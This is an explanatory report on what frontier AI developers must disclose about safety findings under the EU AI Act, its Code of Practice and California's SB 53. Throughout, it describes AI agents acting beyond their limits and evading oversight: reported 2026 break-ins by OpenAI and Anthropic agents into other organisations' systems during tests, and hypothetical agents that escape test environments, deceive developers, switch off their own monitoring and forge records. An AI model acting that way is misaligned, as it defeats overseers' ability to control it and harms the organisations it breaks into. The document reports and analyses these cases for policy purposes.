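# What frontier AI developers must tell governments about safety

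## What does it mean to report a safety finding to a government?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. While building and testing a model, they learn about dangers that outsiders cannot easily see. A safety finding is anything a developer learns about the danger of its model, from a test result to an accident. For example, a test may show that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, an intruder may copy the model, or the model may do something its operators had forbidden. The European Union (since August 2025) and California (since January 2026) require developers to report some of these findings to public authorities, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. Governments learn much of the rest only if the company chooses to tell them.

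### Frontier models and training compute

"Frontier" loosely describes the leading edge of the technology, but a law needs a precise threshold. Legislators have mostly set it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data and general output that people can adapt to many different tasks. Such a model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to perform that many.

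The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". European officials can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, according to a guide to these laws by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The US state laws also consider company size, placing their heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

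California's count of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply to it before it has a finished model.

Compute thresholds use the number of operations in training as a proxy for a model's potential to do harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that models tend to become more capable as developers spend more compute on training them, and more capable models have more potential to do harm. Both relationships are rough, but a company can calculate its compute before training starts, which nobody can do for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a compromise between what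 lawmakers care about and what they can measure, and acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. A model trained with nine-tenths of the threshold compute could therefore still be dangerous.

The thresholds also stay fixed while training compute grows. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and at that pace models go from the European threshold to the Californian one in about twenty months. In February 2025, no known model had passed the Californian threshold of 10^26. The paper also notes that regulators rely on figures supplied by developers and have no independent technical means of checking them.

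*Beyond Training* (2026) finds no threshold regime that attaches a duty to the compute a model uses after training, when it answers questions. Yet a developer can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, without any additional training. Developers can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

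### Why the developer knows first

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but policymakers often know none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these gaps "information asymmetries".

Outsiders can try a released model for themselves. Wei and Heim (2025) observe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that knowledge of harm also spreads after release to users and to the businesses that build on the model. Regulators lack these sources for an unreleased model, and cannot independently find out that it exists, what it can do or how the company's staff are using it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which officials need facts such as the training compute to establish that a company falls under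 the law, but may have no power to demand those facts until they have established that it does.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the gap to widen. Developers use their own models first, their internal models are usually more capable than their public ones, and these internal models may run with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in five days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause.

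### Five kinds of finding

A carmaker makes a fair comparison, since its engineers run into all five.

The first is the result of a dangerous-capability test in which the developer finds that the model can do something harmful, such as give expert help with a pathogen. No one has been harmed. It is like a carmaker seeing a fuel tank split in a crash test. Wei and Heim would call the split tank a hazard, meaning a condition of the system, rather than an incident, which is an event.

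A security breach is an event in which the model is the target. The worst case is theft of the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision.

When a model acts against instructions, the model itself is the source of the problem. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) assigned to sort invoices might start paying them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, US federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA dated October 2026, calls the serious cases "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an attacker has slipped the agent a hidden command, the guidance treats the action as instructed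 by the attacker, and the event is not primarily a control incident. One event can also be two kinds of finding. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers causes a control incident at its developer and a security breach at the other company.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when a car drifts over the center line on an empty road or a firewall stops an agent from opening a forbidden connection. Definitions differ on what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim use harm as the test, so they count an agent's escape from its test environment as a near miss if it hurts nobody. The federal agencies use loss of control, so they count the same escape as an incident whether or not it affects an outsider, and an escape that almost succeeded as a near miss. Companies using different definitions would therefore log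 the same harmless escape differently.

The last kind of finding is the internal risk assessment, which is a judgment. Staff use the test results, the incidents and the state of the safeguards to estimate how likely the model is to cause serious harm, just as the carmaker's engineers might write a memo on how many fires to expect per million cars. The assessment can be wrong, but it is the finding from which a government learns most about what the company itself believes.

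### Five kinds of duty

A law can get at these findings in several ways, and none of them reaches all five.

The most familiar duty is to report an event, which a company must do within a set number of hours or days. What it must report depends on how the law defines the event. Arnold and Llerena object that the US state definitions mostly require death, injury or enormous damage, so the report arrives after the harm is done, when the government would probably have heard of it anyway.

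A duty to report at intervals applies even when no particular event has occurred. California, for instance, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Periodic reporting suits dangers that build up slowly. But if the duty covers only the assessments a company happens to make, and the law sets no minimum for them, the company can reduce what it must report by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena therefore want mandatory minimum requirements.

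A duty to file before release applies when a company decides to put a model on the market. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance with the AI Act, must send the European AI Office a report on the model and its risks before release. A company that keeps a model for its own use does not have this duty.

The fourth kind of reporting is answering a regulator's questions, where the official starts the exchange. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* discusses a US proposal that would require developers to hand over code, training data and even model weights on request. Such a power matters because first reports contain little detail. After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders wanted to know how hard the test environment had been to escape and how long OpenAI had taken to notice, but a short incident notice need not include either. Officials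 can use this power only if they know there is somebody to ask.

The duty not to make false statements differs from all of these because a company can satisfy it by saying nothing. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an unreleased model, and the results suggest that it could guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon. Nobody has made one, the model did what the testers asked, and its weights are secure. Must the developer tell California?

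A worrying test result is not on the state's list of critical safety incidents, so the company does not have to report it as one. The model has not been released, so no release disclosures are due. No official has asked about the result or knows there is anything to ask about, and the company has made no false statement because it has said nothing. The only remaining route is the regular three-monthly submission. A summary is due with the next one only if staff are already using the model inside the company and the company's assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use covers the test. A company could arguably leave a weapons test out of that assessment, because such a test mostly concerns what outsiders might do with a released model.

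The answer changes if the company releases the model, because a large developer must then publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It also changes if the chief executive tells an interviewer that none of the company's models could help with a weapon. The ban on false statements then becomes relevant, even though the test result is the same.

### Governments and the public

The October guidance lists "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly" as separate practices, and puts a third, coordination with affected parties, ahead of both. The laws also treat the government and the public as separate audiences. In California, a company publishes a summary of a new model's risk assessment on its website, and may redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports and the quarterly summaries go to a state office and are exempt from the state's public-records law,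 so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request.

Confidentiality can make companies more willing to report safety findings candidly. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems both help the industry learn from accidents and hold companies to account, because a company that expects a fine is reluctant to volunteer what it knows. Arnold and Llerena reply, in effect, that a secret report helps nobody, since most of the experts who analyzed the Hugging Face breach work outside government and could analyze it only because at least some of the facts were public. These positions are compatible as long as the law provides for a full report to officials and a shorter one to the public.

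### Law, guidance, promise and demand

News coverage often fails to distinguish between statements with completely different legal force. A law is binding once a legislature has enacted it and its starting date has passed. For example, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety act on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported, but the act doesn't require developers to report anything for the rest of that year.

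Guidance is official advice. The October document describes all ten of its key practices as voluntary, so skipping "Notify Government" does not break any law. The EU's Code of Practice is harder to classify because no company has to sign it, but one that declines, as Meta has, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act.

A promise is a commitment a company makes itself, such as agreeing to let a government body test a model before release. In the United States that body is CAISI, which appears in the October guidance under a new name, CAISSI. A promise can become a legal obligation. California requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so METR describes the commitments in such a framework as legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

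A political demand is not legally binding, even when it is written as a detailed bill. In July 2026, the business news site PYMNTS described a proposal in Congress that would require companies to notify the US Department of Commerce of certain dangerous incidents within seven days. That deadline has no legal force unless Congress passes the proposal. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the US had no broad requirement for developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm.

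For the European Union and the United States, the laws written specifically for the most capable models stand as follows on 6 December 2026.

In force:

- EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk: since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the AI Office possible since 2 August 2026
- California, SB 53: since 1 January 2026

Starting on 1 January 2027:

- New York, RAISE Act
- Illinois, SB 315 (some parts not until 1 January 2028)

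## What must developers report to the European Union?

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a very capable model to report, without being asked, when the model crosses the threshold for systemic risk and when a serious incident happens. The Act does not require developers to report worrying test results, but companies that have signed the Code of Practice have agreed to include them in a report due when they release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, has been able to demand information that a company has not volunteered.

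### Crossing the threshold

Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that, under Article 51, a model acquires systemic-risk status if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. A model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that the model will meet it. The ten thousand chips that would need four months to reach California's threshold would pass the European one in twelve days. A company that has reserved such a cluster for a long run knows before it starts that the model will cross the threshold, so the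 notification can be due before there is a model to test.

The notification must show that the model meets the condition, which for most models means giving a compute figure. It does not have to describe what the model can do. A developer may include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

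The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification, if it discovers the model itself or if its scientific panel of independent experts flags the model in a formal alert. After six months, a company with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider its model's designation. The Commission must also keep a public list of systemic-risk models, with allowance for trade secrets, so outsiders should at least be able to find out which models the heavier duties cover.

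### Four duties, one of them a report

Those heavier duties are in Article 55, and have applied since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a nonprofit's annotated copy of the text, lists four. A developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks that arise during development
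- "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Only the third duty involves telling the government anything. A developer can fulfil the duty to evaluate by running the tests and writing them up. Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, requires the developer to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, but the developer has to hand it over only when the AI Office asks.

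The text of the Act alone would require the developer of the unreleased model that could help make a chemical weapon to report its test result only if the AI Office asked.

Developers send incident reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Officials must keep confidential anything they receive under Article 55, including trade secrets. The Act does not require developers to tell the public.

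### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- **(a) Death or serious harm to health.** One victim is enough.
- **(b) Disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption must be both "serious and irreversible". A blackout that engineers repair the same evening is serious, but a company could argue that it was not irreversible.
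- **(c) Infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.** This is probably the widest of the four. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an AI agent that broke into a database of personal records could cause a serious incident without injuring anybody.
- **(d) Serious harm to property or the environment.** The definition names no sum of money, unlike the US state laws with their $1 billion.

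The words "leads to" mean the harm must already have happened, so a near miss is not a serious incident, and neither is the discovery that a model could help with a weapon. But the word "indirectly" broadens the definition. If a criminal follows a model's advice and somebody dies, the model has arguably led to the death, even though a person carried out the act.

The definition also doesn't match the duty. It concerns an AI *system*, such as a finished chatbot or a hospital's triage tool, while Article 55 binds the company that made the *model* inside it. A developer whose model runs in thousands of other companies' products may be among the last to learn that one of them has hurt someone. The AI Office has since opened a reporting channel for businesses that build on models, along with a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the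 AI Office's first requests for information*.

The list does not include theft of a model's weights. Copying the weights does not by itself kill anyone or disrupt infrastructure such as a power station, and it is arguable whether it counts as "serious harm to property". The Code of Practice is clearer on this point.

### The safety framework and the model report

The Code's chapter on safety and security asks signatories for two documents that the Act never mentions by name.

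One required document is the safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models. It must be ready within four weeks of the Article 52 notification and at least two weeks before release, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days after the company approves it. The framework divides risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier requires. In it, the company also estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, which gives officials warning before the model is trained.

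The other is the model report, which covers a single model and comes closest to a duty to report findings before harm. It contains:

- a description of the model and its uses, including any use in developing or overseeing other models
- the results of the risk assessment and of the tests behind it, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the company's reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would stop holding
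- any reports by independent outside evaluators

The samples are meant to let officials interpret the results themselves rather than trust a score. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control of the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

If the developer with the chemical-weapon result has signed the Code and wants to release the model, it must tell the AI Office what the test found and why it considers its safeguards good enough. This is far more information than a serious-incident report would contain, and the developer must provide it even if no one has been hurt.

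The report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market, so the AI Office may not receive it until the morning of the launch. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. For its most capable models on the market, it then updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

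The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) complicates the general rule that a model kept for internal use needs no report. It counts a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 3, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a developer whose engineers in Dublin work every day with an unreleased model might have to report it to the AI Office, while one that kept the model in San Francisco would not. The exemption comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which guide interpretation but create no duties, and no court has ruled on the question.

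### Who has signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers these reports. Meta refused to sign, and the list included no Chinese developers.

If a company has not signed the Code, the Commission assesses the other means of compliance it proposes. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about them. A company that refuses to sign therefore avoids a fixed timetable but has to build its own case that it complies.

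### Deadlines for reporting an incident

The Act's only deadline for a serious incident is "without undue delay". The Code replaces it with a number of days, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarizes:

| What happened | Named in Article 3(49)? | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
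| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | Yes | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The deadline is shorter for a stolen model or a failing power grid than for a death, presumably because either can get worse by the hour and officials can still do something about it.

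The five-day deadline covers theft of model weights, though its scope is debatable. The Code's deadlines are for serious incidents, so a signatory could argue that a breach must cause one of the Act's four harms before any deadline applies. But theft of weights will rarely cause such a harm within days, so on that reading the Code's mention of it would hardly ever matter.

In the first report, the company describes, to the best of its knowledge, the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company does not yet know something, it says so in the report. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

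The company can submit two harder items later. One is a root-cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any pattern in the company's monitoring that might be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. The company must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

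Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a death. The first report is due by 11 March and the next by 8 April. If the developer resolves the matter on 20 April, the final report, with the root cause, is due by 19 June. Officials could wait more than three months for a full explanation, although the developer should add what it has found to each update. The developer can report several similar incidents together if it meets the deadlines for the earliest one. It must keep its records for at least five years.

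Incident reports cover near misses only as background to an incident that caused harm. Under the Code, a near miss may also give a company reason to reassess its safety framework. But a near miss alone does not trigger any of the four reporting deadlines, so a developer whose agents almost escape every week can go months without filing an incident report.

### What is binding

Articles 52 and 55 bind every developer that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code. The deadlines in the table come from the Code and are not legally binding in the same way. Signatories accept "binding obligations" according to act legal, which also describes the Code as a voluntary tool. The second description is safer. A signatory that reports a death on the twelfth day has broken its commitment under the Code, but not necessarily the Act. To fine it for being late,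 the Commission would have to show that the delay was "undue" under the Act, and the missed deadline would be good evidence of that. The same twelve days would be harder to judge for a company that hasn't signed the Code.

Following the Code also does not guarantee that a company has complied with the AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance, and Article 55(2) lets developers rely on it. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Article 55 grants that presumption only for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request.

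The Commission's reporting form has a similar status. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the form to 4 November 2025 and describes it as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow the Code. A company may report in another format. The form came with an assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is the Commission's own position, and the law firm act legal doubts that it will necessarily hold in practice. The assurance would not stop a victim's lawyers from asking for the report.

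### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in the summer of 2026, left these duties in place. It is best known for postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* marks the amended definitions, and "serious incident" is not among them. The Commission's text of Article 52 shows no changes either.

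The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation. Under the original Act, the Commission could have used that power to give the Code general validity across the EU, which was one way to turn the deadlines in the table into law.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, which would normally include a company's own chatbot. For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Act doesn't give it these powers over models, but the same companies often make both.

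Article 73 separately requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents, normally to national authorities. Under the Omnibus, developers report to the AI Office instead when it supervises the system.

### The AI Office's powers

The duties on models could not be enforced in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, the AI Office can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for one with €20 billion would be €600 million. A company can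 be fined for breaching its duties under the Act, refusing access to a model, failing to answer a request, or giving a misleading answer.

A developer that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. Because frontier developers replace their models so often, the later deadline mostly covers models they no longer consider their best.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets officials ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show it what they tested. The Commission may appoint outside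 experts to do the work, after considering their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months.

A fine takes longer because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and that period restarts if it takes a step in the investigation. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

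Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange with the company, and expects these dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify.

Staffing is one reason to doubt how hard the AI Office will press developers. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Forty people can read model reports, but checking them against the models is a much larger job. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including compute figures and evaluation results.

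### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's safety requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Some developers of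 advanced models got no safety request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

These questions are about how a company handles danger, and none requires it to report a particular finding. A developer could answer them all in full without mentioning the worst result its testers had ever seen. Officials can still use the answers to decide where to look next.

"Simple" may also have a legal meaning. Under the Omnibus, the maker of an AI system may decline a simple request, though any answer it gives must be correct. It must comply with a request made by formal decision. Those provisions do not cover requests about models, which Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer. But according to the same report, if a company ignores the first request, the Commission can issue another, and a fine becomes possible after that.

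In October the inquiry turned to specific incidents. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding ones. Both US companies had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that it judged these insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on how far developers can still monitor their models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

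By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A duty to report serious incidents does not give officials a count of all the others, and four months after the first incident became public they still had to ask how many there had been in total.

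*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act's exemption for research covers the break-ins. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment, in which case the investigations would center on the duty to assess risks rather than the duty to report incidents. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

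## What must developers report to California?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Three of the four kinds of incident count only once they have caused harm. The law also requires large developers to send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries cover unreleased models, which the EU usually gets no routine reports about.

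### Who has which duties

The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives every frontier developer some duties that bear on safety findings, whatever its revenue. It must:

- report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models
- publish a basic transparency report with each new model it releases
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
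- let its safety staff take serious concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority without retaliation

A large frontier developer must also:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- add summaries of its risk assessments, and their results, to the transparency report
- send Cal OES the summaries about internal use
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

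The revenue of affiliated companies counts toward the $500 million that makes a developer "large", so a technology group can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. A startup that has raised billions from investors might train a very large model and still stay under the limit because it has sold little. It would still have to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to report them, because the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers.

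### Four kinds of critical safety incident

| What happens | Harm required | Example that would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights without authorization | "death or bodily injury" | A spy agency copies the weights and has not yet hurt anyone |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | On the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that does $900 million in damage |
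| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | "death or bodily injury" | An agent runs for a week on another company's servers and injures nobody |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The model does the same in a test designed to provoke it |

Developers must report weight theft or loss of control if it injures even one person. The injury need not be serious, but property damage alone is not enough. Suppose an agent gets out of its developer's control and wrecks $900 million worth of computer systems at a port. If nobody is injured, the developer doesn't have to report a loss of control, and the damage is too small to count as a catastrophic risk. If the agent also causes a crane to break a worker's wrist, the developer must report the incident to the state within 15 days.

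A risk of large losses is catastrophic under SB 53 only if the losses would come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step would not meet this last condition, however large the losses. The law also excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage to property.

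The injury requirement matters most for stolen weights. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has five days to report such a theft, although the Code's wording leaves room for argument. In California, the company does not have to report the theft unless it injures somebody or contributes to a catastrophe, and the company may never find out that this has happened. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to answer opponents' concerns, partly by limiting certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The law's whistleblower chapter still has a slightly wider definition, which also counts a theft of weights that causes loss of property, as a theft of something so valuable arguably always does. But that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, not what the company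 must report.

### Deception without injury

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage, and it is defined narrowly. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The definition doesn't cover an agent that leaves its test environment through a connection somebody left open, because the agent has deceived no one, or a model that lies to a customer rather than to the developer.

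The deception must also take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers run such evaluations to find out whether a model will deceive them, and deception during one is not reportable. "This behavior" means the deception, so a developer could not safely rely on the exemption if a model falsified its logs to hide what it was doing during a test of its hacking ability.

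Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets no threshold for "materially", and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception meets this standard. An agent that hides a failed software test from its engineers probably would not qualify. An agent that switches off the monitoring of its own actions and forges the records might, but the developer could argue that the agent had too little access to cause a catastrophe.

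### Fifteen days or 24 hours

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, which can be long after the event. If a company learns on 3 March that someone has copied its weights, and on 20 June that the thief has used them to injure someone, it has discovered a critical safety incident only on 20 June and must report it by 5 July. The Code of Practice starts its reporting periods when the company reasonably suspects that its model was involved, whereas SB 53 mentions only discovery. A Californian developer that is still investigating can therefore argue that its 15 days have not begun.

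If the incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" this one, but the law doesn't specify whether a developer that has told the police must still report to Cal OES. Reporting to both would be the safe course.

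The 24-hour rule applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Most kinds of incident require harm to have happened, so the rule mostly helps to prevent further injuries. If a company discovers that a terrorist group has its model weights but has not yet hurt anyone with them, SB 53 sets no deadline for reporting it.

### What goes into the report

An incident report can be very brief. Cal OES's reporting mechanism must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. SB 53 does not require the report to describe the cause, the victims or the company's response, all of which a signatory of the Code of Practice must eventually describe. A company that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. SB 53 also gives Cal OES no power to demand further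 details, so officials can only request them.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Giving the model to an outside evaluator for testing does not count as deployment. A company can therefore have a model write its software or help with its research for months without publishing anything about the model.

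The summaries of internal risk partly fill this gap. A large developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule. If a developer chose to report once a year, the state would probably have to persuade a court that this was unreasonable.

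For example, a developer's agents might write most of its code, including the code that monitors them. Its staff might assess whether an agent could weaken the monitoring unnoticed, and what it could do afterward. If they concluded that an agent probably could, and that the result might be catastrophic, the company would have to include this in its next summary even if no agent had ever tried. The company would not have to file an incident report until an agent had deceived it or done harm.

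A company that makes no assessments has nothing to summarize. The safety framework limits this loophole somewhat, because it must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The company must follow its framework, so if it has promised an assessment before its engineers start using a new model, it breaks the law by skipping one, though a vaguer promise would be easier to keep. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, so a company with an undemanding framework may have little to send.

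An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they used internally. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". The clause in SB 53 that allows the state to forward incident and whistleblower reports to other authorities does not mention these summaries, and the state's yearly report on incidents does not include them. California's information about unreleased models may therefore stay with a few people at Cal OES.

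### What developers publish

The state can also read two documents that the developer publishes on its website. One is the framework, which the developer must review at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. A developer that drops a safeguard must therefore explain why publicly, but it can do so after dropping it.

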